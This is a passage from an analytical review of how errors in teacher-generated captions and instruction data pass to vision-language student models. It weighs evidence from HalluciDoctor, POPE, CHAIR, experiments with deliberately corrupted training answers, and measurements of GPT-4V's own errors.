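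More recently, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic finding but disputed the explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on an equal mix of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the models had known fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but it did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

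Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. A million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while a million with random codes lowered it by at most 4. If a habit of answering without knowledge had caused the harm, both kinds should have caused it, because the model knew nothing about either. They favour interference as the explanation. The model represents similar names in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can disturb what it has stored about Milan.

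This is a serious objection to reading Gekhman's results as evidence that models learn a general habit of making unsupported claims. However, Kaplan and colleagues measured how many known facts a model forgets, not how readily it makes claims about things it never knew.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to measuring the second. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on ordinary requests and long answers. Three versions of the training set had the same requests, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but differed in how many of the factual claims in the answers the model already knew. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people:

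| Share of claims the model knew | Refusals | Supported claims, as a share of those in the biographies it wrote | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The three models differed in how often they refused, even though all had trained on the same number of refusals. Kang's account offers an explanation. In the first version, a refusal was the only response the model saw to things it didn't know. In the other two, it also saw confident claims about such things, and it imitated those. This looks much more like learning a general permission to make claims about unknown things than like forgetting. However, a training set with half its claims unknown did about as much harm as one with all of them unknown. Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on one model and one dataset, and they could not keep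 the number of claims per answer equal. The more accurate model also gave users fewer correct facts in total, because it refused so often.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work on text models which found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A visual student with the same tendency might sometimes report a traffic light in a picture of a kitchen.

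### How far this carries over to images

A visual student has evidence that these text models lacked, because the image is part of its input. If a street has no traffic light, a training answer that mentions one contradicts the image. Studies of unknown facts don't cover this case, but text models that answer questions from supplied documents are a closer parallel. Becker and colleagues cite work by Thulke and colleagues (2025), who removed training answers that were unfaithful to the supplied documents. The resulting model kept more closely to its documents, which suggests that models learn to disregard their input when training answers disregard it.

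The parallel with unknown facts is much better for details the student can't make out, and Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues tested this directly in *Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024). They started with detailed captions written by people who had seen the images, turned each caption into questions, and had the student answer every question several times. If more than 20% of its answers to a question were wrong, they had Google's Gemini remove the detail it asked about or make it vaguer, so that "three limousines" became "vehicles". Then they fine-tuned the student on the edited captions.

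The edits made the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA considerably more accurate. Human raters judged that 33.4% of its statements contradicted the image after training on the original captions, and 17.1% after training on the edited ones. For another model, PaliGemma, the figure hardly changed (20.4% and 18.3%). But LLaVA's descriptions also shrank from 109 words to 55 and covered 31.8% of the details in the reference captions, down from 48.1%. Shorter captions alone don't seem to explain the gain in accuracy, because simply cutting sentences gave a worse balance between accuracy and detail. The human ratings cover only 20 images per model, but the automatic ratings changed in the same direction.

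This matches the last row of the traffic-light table, where true statements about things the student can't see lead it to make false ones. *HallE-Control* (2023) similarly distinguishes objects that the vision encoder can recognize from objects that the language model supplies from its general knowledge, and links the second group to hallucination.

The parallel may be weaker when training is short. In Gekhman's experiments, unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped at its best point, after 5 to 10 passes, because the model had learned few of them by then. LLaVA's three passes would seem safe by that standard, but Gekhman's unknown facts were isolated, so the model had to memorize each one. A visual student can instead learn from thousands of examples that streets usually have traffic lights. The text-model results are therefore weak evidence of how fast false associations form.

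### Random and systematic errors

A student doesn't have to reproduce every error in its training data. Suppose the teacher names the right colour of a bag in 40% of its descriptions, and its errors are random and spread evenly over ten other colours. Each wrong colour then appears in only 6% of descriptions, so the right one is still the most probable answer. A student that can see the bag and always chooses its most probable word will name the right colour every time.

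Now suppose the teacher has the same error rate but says "black" whenever it has no information. For a red bag, "black" has a probability of 60% and "red" 40%. A student that always chooses the most probable word will call every red bag black, so it makes the error more often than the teacher. A student that samples words according to their probabilities is wrong 60% of the time in both cases. Whether random errors cancel therefore depends partly on how the student picks its words.

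In a multiple-choice experiment by Kang and colleagues, a model's guesses on unfamiliar test questions depended on the answers it had been trained to give to unfamiliar questions. When those training answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model still guessed, but its guesses approached an even spread, with no preference for a particular wrong answer. When half of them were B and half were C, its guesses moved towards B and C.

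A student model may learn to invent details even when the teacher's inventions are random. If the teacher ends every street description with an object that isn't in the image, chosen at random from a hundred, no single object becomes likely, but the student still learns that one more object should follow, so it has to name something when it reaches that point.

A text-only teacher's errors are unlikely to be random. GPT-4 wrote all of LLaVA's data under the same few instructions, and when the captions and boxes left out a detail, it could only guess from what is usual in such a scene. Its guesses about streets would therefore tend to be similar, and the student's training data would repeatedly mention the same few objects for images that did not show them.

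## How many errors did the data contain, and did students repeat them?

In 2023, Yu and colleagues used a method they called HalluciDoctor to estimate how much of the LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 data was false and to remove as many false statements as they could. They then trained the same students on the original and the cleaned data. The comparison provides fairly direct evidence that students inherit errors from a text-only teacher. However, other AI models did the counting and cleaning, and students would make some errors even if their training data had none.

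### Counting the errors

CHAIR covers only objects, so Yu and colleagues extended it to relations and attributes. For each dataset, they computed the share of sentences with at least one false statement of each kind:

| Dataset | False object | False relation | False attribute | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct-158K | 28.1% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 96.1 |
| MiniGPT-4's 3,500 descriptions | 22.6% | 35.6% | 31.6% | 70.8 |

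The paper's headline number, 32.6%, is the mean of the three LLaVA figures. One sentence can contain several kinds of error, so the share of sentences with any error is a different number, which must be at least 36%.

These figures depend heavily on the method used to identify errors. COCO's annotators labelled only 80 kinds of object and no relations, so Yu and colleagues used two AI models to produce the reference labels. They used GroundingDINO, a detector that looks for objects named in words, to check which objects were in the image, and BLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, to check the relations and attributes. If the detector misses a small cup in the background, a correct mention of the cup counts as an error, and if it reports a cup that isn't there, an invented cup goes uncounted. The paper doesn't give error rates for either model, so we can't tell whether 28.1% is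 too high or too low.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later got a very different result in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, when they scored the captioning examples in LLaVA-1.5's training data with ordinary CHAIR. They describe the training text as almost free of hallucination, but they show the values only in a chart.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the measures check different things. CHAIR checks only COCO's 80 kinds of object, and GPT-4 had the labels for these when it wrote its detailed descriptions, so a clean score mainly shows that it copied the labels correctly. CHAIR doesn't check GPT-4's guesses about anything else, such as wheels, gaze, colours and positions. The descriptions could therefore score well and still contain a false relation in every third sentence.

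### Removing the errors

HalluciDoctor's cleaning procedure assumes that several models looking at the same image will tend to agree about what is there and disagree about what isn't. It has four steps:

1. A parser splits the training text into small claims, each about an object, an attribute or a relation.
2. ChatGPT turns each claim into a question. In the paper's example, the claim that a man is fishing on a lawn becomes "Where is the man fishing?"
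3. Three vision-language models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) answer the question from the image. Another program scores how well each answer matches the claim.
4. If the average score is below 0.5, ChatGPT deletes the claim and smooths the sentence. Its instructions forbid it to put anything else in the claim's place.

For a claim $a$ and its question $q$, the average is

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{x=1}^{3} B(a, a_x \mid q),$$

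where $a_x$ is the answer from model $x$ and $B$ is the degree of match. Suppose the training text mentions traffic lights and the three answers match this claim with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, so ChatGPT removes the traffic lights.

One of the paper's examples describes a girl reading on the floor of a purple living room. The cleaned version no longer gives the positions of the two chairs, places the two teddy bears on the floor, or mentions a bird near the top of the scene, which had a whole sentence to itself. It keeps the guess that the bears relate to "the girl's playtime". Birds are one of COCO's 80 object categories, so GPT-4 may have had a box labelled "bird", perhaps around an ornament or a picture on the wall. If so, ordinary CHAIR would count the bird as correct, while HalluciDoctor treats it as a hallucination.

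After cleaning, the share of LLaVA sentences with a false object fell from 28.1% to 8.3%. False relations fell from 36.0% to 20.7% and false attributes from 33.7% to 17.1%. The relation and attribute figures probably overstate the improvement, because BLIP produced the reference labels for both, and two of the three models that vote on claims, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, are its successors. If all three BLIP models misread the same detail, a true claim is first counted as an error, and deleting it is then counted as a correction. The larger fall in false objects is better evidence because GroundingDINO, which produced the object labels, is not from the BLIP family.

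Yu and colleagues also had people rate 200 examples from each version. The total accuracy score rose from 371 before cleaning to 451 after, while the quality score hardly changed (412 before, 405 after). If the raters used the 0-to-3 scale from the paper's other human evaluation, average accuracy rose from 1.86 to 2.26, which means they still found many faults in the cleaned text.

### Adding objects in unusual places

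Yu and colleagues made a second version of the data to weaken false associations, such as the one between roads and cars. It adds examples of often-invented objects in scenes where they rarely appear. For example, a program inserts a car into a photograph of such a scene, and the sentence "There is also a car in the image" is added to the image's text.

The difficulty is to find scenes that are unusual but still plausible. Suppose the invented object is a car and its most frequent companion is a road, and the two appear together $n^*$ times. For every other object $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of times it appears with a car, and $m_i$ the number of times it appears with a road. When neither number exceeds $n^*$, the score is

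$$S_i = \frac{n^*}{\max(n_i, 1)} \times \frac{m_i}{n^*}.$$

The first factor is larger for objects rarely seen with cars, and the second is larger for objects that fit the kind of place where cars are found. In an invented example where $n^*$ is 1,000, a bench that appears 50 times with a car and 400 times with a road scores 20 × 0.4 = 8. A bathtub that appears once with each scores 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. A traffic light that appears 900 times with each also scores 1, so the program would choose a scene with a bench.

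### What happened to the students

Yu and colleagues trained two students, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, each with about 7 billion parameters. For each student, they started every run from the same checkpoint, saved after the model had learned to connect images and text but before instruction tuning. They changed only the instruction data between runs. The students then described 500 images that were not in the LLaVA data.

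The table gives the share of sentences in these descriptions that contain each kind of error. It also gives scores on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions where higher scores are better. MME's perception part tests recognizing what is in an image, and its cognition part tests reasoning.

| Student | Instruction data | False object | False relation | False attribute | MME perception | MME cognition |
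|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Original LLaVA | 35.0% | 34.8% | 26.3% | 860 | 289 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Cleaned | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% | 889 | 318 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Cleaned, with added examples | 16.6% | 17.1% | 20.3% | 955 | 321 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Original LLaVA | 32.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% | 967 | 276 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Cleaned | 22.2% | 21.1% | 24.2% | 1,043 | 282 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Cleaned, with added examples | 19.3% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 1,114 | 303 |

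Cleaning the data reduced false objects by 44% for MiniGPT-4 and 32% for mPLUG-Owl, and neither student's MME score fell. These are large effects, given that the images, the training procedure and most of the text stayed the same.

Accuracy on attributes improved much less. The share of training sentences with a false attribute halved, but the students' attribute errors fell by only about 17%. Poor vision may be the main reason students get colours and sizes wrong, in which case more accurate training text would help little. But mPLUG-Owl's attribute errors fell from 24.2% to 16.5% when its training data gained examples that only state that an object is present. That drop is hard to explain if poor vision causes most attribute errors, and it suggests that the attribute scores are noisy or that the added examples reduced the student's errors in general.

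The results also give a rough idea of how many errors were inherited. Cleaning lowered the share of training sentences with a false object by 19.8 percentage points, and MiniGPT-4's share fell by 15.4 points. If it kept falling at this rate, MiniGPT-4 would still have false objects in about 13% of its sentences after training on perfectly clean data. The same calculation gives about 18% for mPLUG-Owl. Bad data would then account for more than half of MiniGPT-4's false objects but somewhat less than half of mPLUG-Owl's. The exact numbers aren't reliable, because the estimates draw a straight line through two points and the labels for the training data and the test images came from different sources. But it would be surprising if clean data removed all of the errors.

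### Did shorter text cause the improvement?

Cleaning also cut the average length of the training text by 9%, from 96.1 to 87.8, so some of the improvement might have come from training on shorter text.

The effect of length is probably small. If MiniGPT-4's sentences also mentioned 9% fewer objects, and each object had the same independent chance of being false, the share of sentences with a false object would fall from 35.0% to about 32.5%. It actually fell to 19.6%. Yu and colleagues also report having the students write descriptions of similar length. The per-object score, which depends less on length, fell from 12.0% to 5.9% for MiniGPT-4 and from 10.6% to 7.6% for mPLUG-Owl.

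POPE provides a further check, because students answer its questions with "yes" or "no" and can't improve by writing less. MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose on all three versions:

| Instruction data | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 75.1% | 65.6% | 63.2% |
| Cleaned | 79.1% | 74.0% | 68.5% |
| Cleaned, with added examples | 80.1% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

The added examples helped most on the adversarial version, as they should if they weaken false associations.

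The procedure may also remove true claims, because it deletes whatever the three checking models don't confirm, including details that are in the image but too small for them to detect. Yanuka and colleagues found that removing details a student can't detect reduces its hallucinations even if those details are true. MiniGPT-4 was both a checker and a student, so its cleaned data was partly fitted to what it could detect. It also improved more than mPLUG-Owl, which was not a checker. The improvement could therefore come from a better match between the text and what the student can detect, as well as from fewer false statements.

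A good control would delete the same number of claims at random and train a student on the result. The closest the paper comes is testing different thresholds on MiniGPT-4. A higher threshold deletes more claims, and above 0.5 it increasingly deletes true ones. The error rate below is the average of the student's six CHAIR scores, and the MME score is the sum of both parts.

| Threshold | Average error rate | MME |
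|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 21.7% | 1,149 |
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 1,153 |
| 0.3 | 16.1% | 1,179 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 1,207 |
| 0.7 | 14.2% | 1,013 |
| 0.9 | 13.6% | 739 |

Up to a threshold of 0.5, the student improved as the program removed more text. Above that, its error rate stopped falling and its MME score fell sharply. If deleting text were enough to make a student more accurate, the higher thresholds should have reduced errors further. The test therefore supports the view that it matters which claims are removed, but it still doesn't separate the effect of removing false claims from that of removing true ones the student can't see.

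### Students invent common objects

Another way to look for inherited errors is to compare the objects that students invent with those common in their training data, as Li, Du and colleagues did in the paper that introduced POPE. They expected students to invent objects that are frequent in the instruction data and objects that often appear with something in the picture.

They tested four students on COCO images. For each image, they computed what share of the invented objects belonged to the 10 or 30 most frequent kinds, then averaged over the images. They did the same for the objects that most often appear with a dining table, using images that contain one:

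| Student | 10 most frequent | 30 most frequent | 10 most frequent with a dining table | 30 most frequent with a dining table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 55% | 75% | 66% | 83% |
| LLaVA | 46% | 68% | 56% | 86% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 42% | 67% | 57% | 90% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46% | 72% | 56% | 91% |

If a student's invented objects were spread evenly across the 80 kinds, the ten most frequent kinds would make up 12.5% of them. The actual shares are about four times as high, so students invent common objects more often than rare ones.

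But this doesn't show that the students learned the habit from false statements. Li, Du and colleagues took the frequencies from COCO's labels rather than from GPT-4's text. An object can be frequent in the training data because it really is in many pictures. A student that can't reliably identify what is in a picture will be right more often if it guesses common objects, even if its teacher never made a mistake.

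MiniGPT-4's scores are another reason for caution. It hallucinated COCO's ten most frequent objects about as often as LLaVA did, even though MiniGPT-4's instruction data described web pictures from Conceptual Captions and LLaVA's described only COCO images. People, chairs and cars are common in most photo collections and in most writing about them, so a student could have learned to hallucinate them at any stage of training.

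In the same paper, Li, Du and colleagues observe that InstructBLIP hallucinated far less than the other students. When asked for a short caption, it mentioned an invented object 3.7% of the time, compared with 32.7% for LLaVA. They suggest that this may be because its training data came from many public datasets with short texts, while most of the other students learned from long texts written by language models. But InstructBLIP's training mixture also included the LLaVA data. Its captions also averaged 8.5 words, compared with 64.3 for LLaVA, so the comparison can't show whether it had learned to be accurate or just to be brief.

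Two students with different training data also invented different objects. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2024) lists the objects that MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl invented most often when describing 2,000 COCO images. The two models' top-ten lists shared only one object, and their top-twenty lists shared nine. MiniGPT-4 most often invented clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl most often invented people and cars. Even for pictures of kitchens, the top-ten lists shared only three objects.

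This seems to conflict with the previous result because Li, Du and colleagues counted only COCO's 80 kinds of object, which don't include clouds or sky. A longer list of possible objects reveals differences between the students. Hu and colleagues plausibly attribute these to training data, since mPLUG-Owl was trained on the LLaVA data and MiniGPT-4 on its own 3,500 descriptions. However, the two models also differ in their vision encoders, their language models and the captioned images used to train them before instruction tuning, and any of these could affect what they hallucinate.

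### Putting errors in on purpose

Researchers can also add errors to existing data instead of removing them, so they know exactly how many there are. Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*, took 100,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's training mixture and had GPT-4o replace some of the answers with wrong ones. For instance, GPT-4o changed the number of giraffes in one answer from three to two, and called them horses in a description. They then used LLaVA-1.5's recipe to train a student with Llama 3.1 8B as its language model, and tested it on 11 benchmarks.

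The student's average score was 61.7 when all the answers in its training data were correct and 39.1 when 60% were wrong. Nearly all of this drop came from the wrong answers themselves rather than from having fewer correct examples, since training on 40,000 correct examples alone gave a score of 59.3.

The damage varied widely by question type. When half of the answers were wrong, the POPE score fell from 84.3 to 62.9 and the MME perception score from 1,480 to 668. Scores on multiple-choice questions fell much less, from 66.9 to 63.8 on MMBench and from 75.5 to 74.0 on ScienceQA.

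Gou and colleagues also ran versions in which they left one of three types of training example correct (short answers, multiple-choice questions or conversations). The student did about as well on that type as a student trained with no wrong answers, even though most of its other training data was wrong. It had learned to give wrong answers to certain kinds of request, but its ability to interpret images was largely intact. Switching off 1.4% of the model's weights, chosen because they mattered for wrong answers and not for correct ones, brought the average score back up from 39.1 to 57.1.

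If this carries over to ordinary training data, students should repeat errors mostly in the kind of answer that contained them. For example, GPT-4's errors should affect LLaVA-1.5's long descriptions much more than its short answers, which it learned mainly from other data. A student could then do well on POPE and still invent things when asked to describe a picture.

But these planted errors are cruder than the ones a teacher makes by accident. GPT-4o had the correct answer and was told to contradict it, so a student could learn the simple rule of answering wrongly. GPT-4's guesses about the LLaVA images were plausible, often true, and mixed with statements taken straight from the captions, so there may be no such rule to learn and no small group of weights to switch off to remove the errors. The experiment shows that students readily learn from false text, but it doesn't measure how much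 harm the LLaVA data did.

### Errors that don't come from false training text

*Visual Hallucination (2024)* lists other proposed causes of hallucination: objects that often appear together, uncertainty, poorly matched images and text, unsuitable training objectives and the language model's biases. It notes that researchers had not agreed on the cause. These causes can also combine. For example, a student with a weak encoder has to guess more often, and its language model influences what it guesses.

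*Hallucinatory Image Tokens (2025)* added noise to images and checked how the objects LLaVA-1.5 invented changed. With enough noise, most of the invented objects were ones the model had not invented for the original images. The paper takes this as evidence that visual problems are a key cause. The test does show that what the model sees affects what it invents, but the training data stayed the same, so it can't show how much the data contributed. A model that had learned to leave out whatever it couldn't see might have responded to the noise by writing less.

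The strongest evidence that students make errors of their own comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues. They had LLaVA-1.5 write new captions for images from its training data and compared these with the captions it had been trained on. They used CHAIR to check both sets for invented objects and found hardly any in the training captions but many, such as cars and chairs, in the new ones. So the student can't have been repeating false statements about those images.

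This rules out the simplest form of inheritance, in which a student memorizes a false statement and repeats it, but not other forms. The training text could still have contained many false statements that CHAIR doesn't cover, and the student may have learned from these to include details it can't detect in the image. Such a student might well hallucinate objects even if its teacher only got colours and positions wrong.

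Li, Zhou and colleagues also built a test called POPEv2 from 500 COCO training images. They made a copy of each image with one object covered by a black patch, then asked models whether that object was in the picture. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly for only 49% of the covered objects, although it recognized 95% of them in the original images. Newer models did better on the covered objects, but among the Qwen2-VL models accuracy fell with size, from 94% for the 2-billion-parameter version to 78% for the 7-billion version and 64% for the 72-billion version.

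The paper interprets these errors as a bias from training. LLaVA-1.5 did better on a similar test made from images it had not been trained on, which supports this interpretation. But some of the "yes" answers may be inferences about what the black patch hides. People checked that the covered objects were no longer visible, but a model could still guess them from the rest of the scene, for example by inferring a dog from a lead next to a patch on a sofa.

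To find where the errors arise, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect dogs from LLaVA-1.5's internal activations. On pictures with the dog covered, the classifiers were right at least about 95% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 81% of the time. The paper concludes that the model has the correct information but loses it in the output layer, the final layer, which turns activations into probabilities for words. That layer also gave high scores to a television and a laptop when a picture contained a remote control but neither of those objects.

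This evidence is limited because the test used only one kind of object, dogs, and the dog was covered in all 177 test pictures. A classifier that always answered "no dog" would have scored 100%. The classifiers probably didn't do that, since they were trained on a balanced set of ordinary pictures, but a black patch could still have pushed them towards "no".

The HalluciDoctor results also show that the output layer can't be the only place where students store such habits. Yu and colleagues trained only the layer that connects MiniGPT-4's vision encoder to its language model, so the output layer was the same in every version. Yet the share of sentences with a false object was 35.0% after training on the original data and 19.6% after training on the cleaned data.

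More recent models still invent objects, though much less often than the student models of 2023. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and two sizes of InternVL3, on POPE's adversarial questions. The models' hallucination rates were between 12.6% and 15.9%. Some of these apparent errors may come from mistakes in COCO's labels, which *RePOPE* found to be wrong or ambiguous for about 6% of the "no" answers.

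To find which parts of each model were responsible, Liu, Zhong and colleagues added so much noise to the image vectors that the model could only guess. They then restored one internal component at a time to its state in a normal run and measured how much this changed the answer. In all five models, some components mainly supported correct answers and others were more active when the model hallucinated. Weakening the second group removed up to 76% of the hallucinations and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. It also reduced false relations but not false attributes, which is another sign that errors about attributes may arise differently.

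The five models have different designs but a similar internal structure, so Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that the structure develops during training. They did not vary the training data, so their results fit several explanations. The components could have formed because a teacher's text contained made-up details, because the language model had learned from ordinary writing which things go together, or because the encoder often gave the student too little information to do better than guess.

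## What improved, and what stayed wrong, when the teacher could see the image?

A teacher that can see the image doesn't have to guess the colour of a bag or the words on a sign. After gaining access to GPT-4V in late 2023, developers used it to write captions and conversations that described much more of each picture than GPT-4's text had. Students trained on this text scored higher on general benchmarks. However, GPT-4V also made false statements about images, and its students did little or no better on hallucination tests than students of the text-only GPT-4.

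### The ShareGPT4V captions

*ShareGPT4V* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2023) presented an early collection of this kind. GPT-4V wrote about 100,000 of the captions, and a smaller model trained to imitate it wrote another 1.2 million.

Half of the first 100,000 images come from COCO. Another 30,000 are captioned web pictures, and 20,000 come from SAM, a collection for training models to outline objects. About 2,000 more show landmarks, celebrities, artworks or scenes with a lot of text.

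Each image source had its own prompt. For ordinary photographs, GPT-4V had to give the types, colours, number, actions and precise locations of objects, include any text, and double-check relative positions. For artworks, the prompt also covered style and genre. For landmarks and celebrities, the prompt supplied the name, so part of GPT-4V's information still came from text. Chen, Li and colleagues did this because they wanted captions to identify the Eiffel Tower instead of describing a tall iron tower.

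All the prompts ended with an instruction to describe only what "one can determine confidently from the image". The 16 requests for detailed descriptions used to generate the LLaVA data included no such instruction. The prompts also discouraged aesthetic descriptions, but the captions are full of them. The captions average 942 characters, compared with 609 for LLaVA's detailed descriptions and 52 for COCO captions.

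The paper's first example, a photograph of a railway station, shows what the teacher gained from the image. One COCO annotator wrote of "a green chain on the tracks", presumably meaning a train. A text-only teacher could not have corrected this, but GPT-4V described a green train. It also mentioned a red signal and distant trees, gave the platform number and quoted two safety notices. None of these details is in the five COCO captions.

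GPT-4V also wrote that the train was moving away from the platform and that people were watching it depart. Among the human annotators, two described the train as arriving, one as leaving and two as passing through. It's often impossible to tell which is happening from a still photograph, so GPT-4V could see the image and still state something that the image doesn't show.

To get more captions at a lower cost, Chen, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Share-Captioner, on the 100,000 that GPT-4V had written. It needed one general instruction instead of separate prompts. It then described 118,000 COCO images, 570,000 SAM images and the 558,000 images from LLaVA-1.5's first training stage. Captioning them took about 44 days on one A100 graphics processor, or roughly three seconds per caption.

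Ten volunteers compared captions by GPT-4V and Share-Captioner for 100 images. They preferred GPT-4V's in 38.2% of cases and Share-Captioner's in 35.3%, and found the two comparable in 26.5%. If every volunteer judged every pair, GPT-4V got 382 votes and Share-Captioner got 353, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The volunteers chose the caption they thought was better, and nobody counted false statements, so a fluent caption with a wrong detail could have won, especially if the detail was hard to check.

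### What the higher benchmark scores measure

Chen, Li and colleagues first tested the captions by swapping them into existing training sets. LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples include 23,000 detailed descriptions written by the text-only GPT-4. The researchers replaced these, 3.5% of the total, with the same number of GPT-4V captions, kept the image sources as similar as possible, and trained the student again.

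The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gained 22.0 points on MME and 1.3 points on MMBench. The MME gain is small, since this model scored about 1,531 on the perception part alone. The original LLaVA, which started from a perception score of only 807, gained 222.8 points on MME and 2.7 on MMBench. The descriptions were 14.5% of its training data.

Share-Captioner's text helped too. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a new student, ShareGPT4V-7B, with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Using GPT-4V's captions in instruction tuning raised the MMBench score from 64.3 to 66.8. Using Share-Captioner's 1.2 million captions alone, in the earlier training stage, raised it to 67.4, and doing both raised it to 68.8. Students trained on the same 558,000 images scored 66.2 on MMBench with short captions from BLIP and 68.3 with long ones from Share-Captioner.

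These results show that longer, richer captions make a student better at recognizing what is in an image, but not whether it makes fewer false statements. The paper's 11 benchmarks don't include POPE or CHAIR, and most call for a short answer or a choice between options. One exception is LLaVA-Bench, whose 60 questions include some requests for detailed descriptions. GPT-4 grades the replies by comparing them with reference answers, so a reply can earn credit for detail even if some of the detail is wrong.

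The swap therefore changed the long descriptions in the training data, but the tests mostly measured short answers. They could have missed a rise or fall in how often the students hallucinate in long descriptions. Gou and colleagues' experiment with deliberately wrong answers suggests that this mismatch matters, because their students repeated errors mainly in the kind of answer that had contained them in training.

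LLaVA's vision encoder stayed frozen, but Chen, Li and colleagues trained the second half of the layers in ShareGPT4V-7B's encoder on Share-Captioner's text. They reasoned that poor captions might damage an encoder but good ones would improve it, and the model scored 2.2 points higher on MMBench than it did with a frozen encoder. But training the encoder this way means that errors in the captions can also change how the model represents the image.

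### LVIS-Instruct4V and ALLaVA

Other developers gave GPT-4V different inputs or had it work in a different order:

| Dataset | What GPT-4V received | What GPT-4V wrote |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4V | The image and a prompt for its source, sometimes with a name | 100,000 captions |
| LVIS-Instruct4V | The image and labelled boxes | 110,000 conversations and 110,000 descriptions |
| ALLaVA | The image, and for some images an existing question | 664,000 captions and 663,000 answers |

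LVIS-Instruct4V, the dataset from *To See is to Believe*, pairs COCO photographs with boxes from LVIS, a separate set of annotations with much finer categories than COCO's 80. GPT-4V could use these labels to find objects it might have missed, and the image for anything the labels left out.

The paper reports more words for position, number, size, colour, material and shape per example in the GPT-4V data than in the LLaVA data. GPT-4V therefore made more statements of the kinds that a text-only teacher had to guess. The word counts don't measure how many of these statements were true.

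*ALLaVA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used no boxes. For each of 469,000 web images, GPT-4V wrote a detailed caption, generated five complex questions, picked one at random and answered it, all in one session. The remaining images came from Vision-FLAN, a collection of older question-answering datasets. For those, the developers kept the original question and had GPT-4V write a caption and a new answer.

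Writing a caption first was meant to help GPT-4V answer questions by putting the image's contents into words. To test this, Chen, Chen and colleagues checked answers to 100 Vision-FLAN questions by hand. GPT-4V was right on 84 when it wrote a caption first and on 78 when it answered directly, a difference that could be chance with only 100 questions. The datasets' original answers were right on 88. The method could also backfire, because GPT-4V uses its own caption as evidence, so a false detail there can lead to a false answer.

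Even with a caption, 16 of the 100 answers were wrong. If the same rate held for all 194,000 Vision-FLAN answers in the dataset, about 31,000 would be wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues list this inaccuracy among the dataset's limitations.

### How often GPT-4V was wrong

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) has the best early measurements of GPT-4V's errors. People marked the false parts of each model's answers to 146 requests, 50 for long image descriptions and the rest mostly short questions. The table gives the share of answers with at least one error of each type. The first column also covers types that the table doesn't list separately.

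| Model | Any error | Object | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 80.8% | 46.6% | 21.2% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 61.0% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4V | 45.9% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

GPT-4V made roughly half as many errors of each listed type as LLaVA, but its rate of 45.9% is still high for a model whose answers other models learn to reproduce. The sample is small, so the true rate for such requests could plausibly be from about 38% to 54%.

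GPT-4V did much better on Object HalBench, an automatic test that applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of COCO images, requested in eight different wordings. It invented an object in 13.6% of its descriptions, compared with 63.0% for LLaVA and 46.3% for LLaVA-1.5. Of all the objects it mentioned, 7.3% were invented, compared with 29.5% for LLaVA and 22.6% for LLaVA-1.5.

GPT-4V was more than four times as reliable as LLaVA by this test, but less than twice as reliable by the human ratings. The two sets of requests differ, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that CHAIR checks only 80 common kinds of object, which GPT-4V seldom invented, while the human annotators also marked wrong counts, positions and other details.

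Yu, Yao and colleagues also tested whether models invent objects that one would expect in a scene. For each of four scenes, they took the ten objects that appear most often in COCO images of that scene. They then compared how often a model invented these objects across all images and in images of that scene alone:

| Scene | GPT-4V, all images | GPT-4V, this scene | LLaVA-1.5, all images | LLaVA-1.5, this scene |
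|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 8.2% | 19.4% | 25.2% | 41.8% |
| Kitchen | 4.6% | 5.7% | 18.9% | 23.9% |
| Bathroom | 5.9% | 13.3% | 22.4% | 30.4% |
| Street | 4.2% | 4.6% | 20.6% | 28.0% |

GPT-4V had lower error rates than LLaVA-1.5 throughout. But its rate in living rooms and bathrooms was more than double its average for the same objects, whereas LLaVA-1.5's rose by about two thirds in living rooms and one third in bathrooms. GPT-4V's remaining errors in these rooms were therefore concentrated on objects that would normally be there, and regular errors like these are the easiest for a student to pick up.

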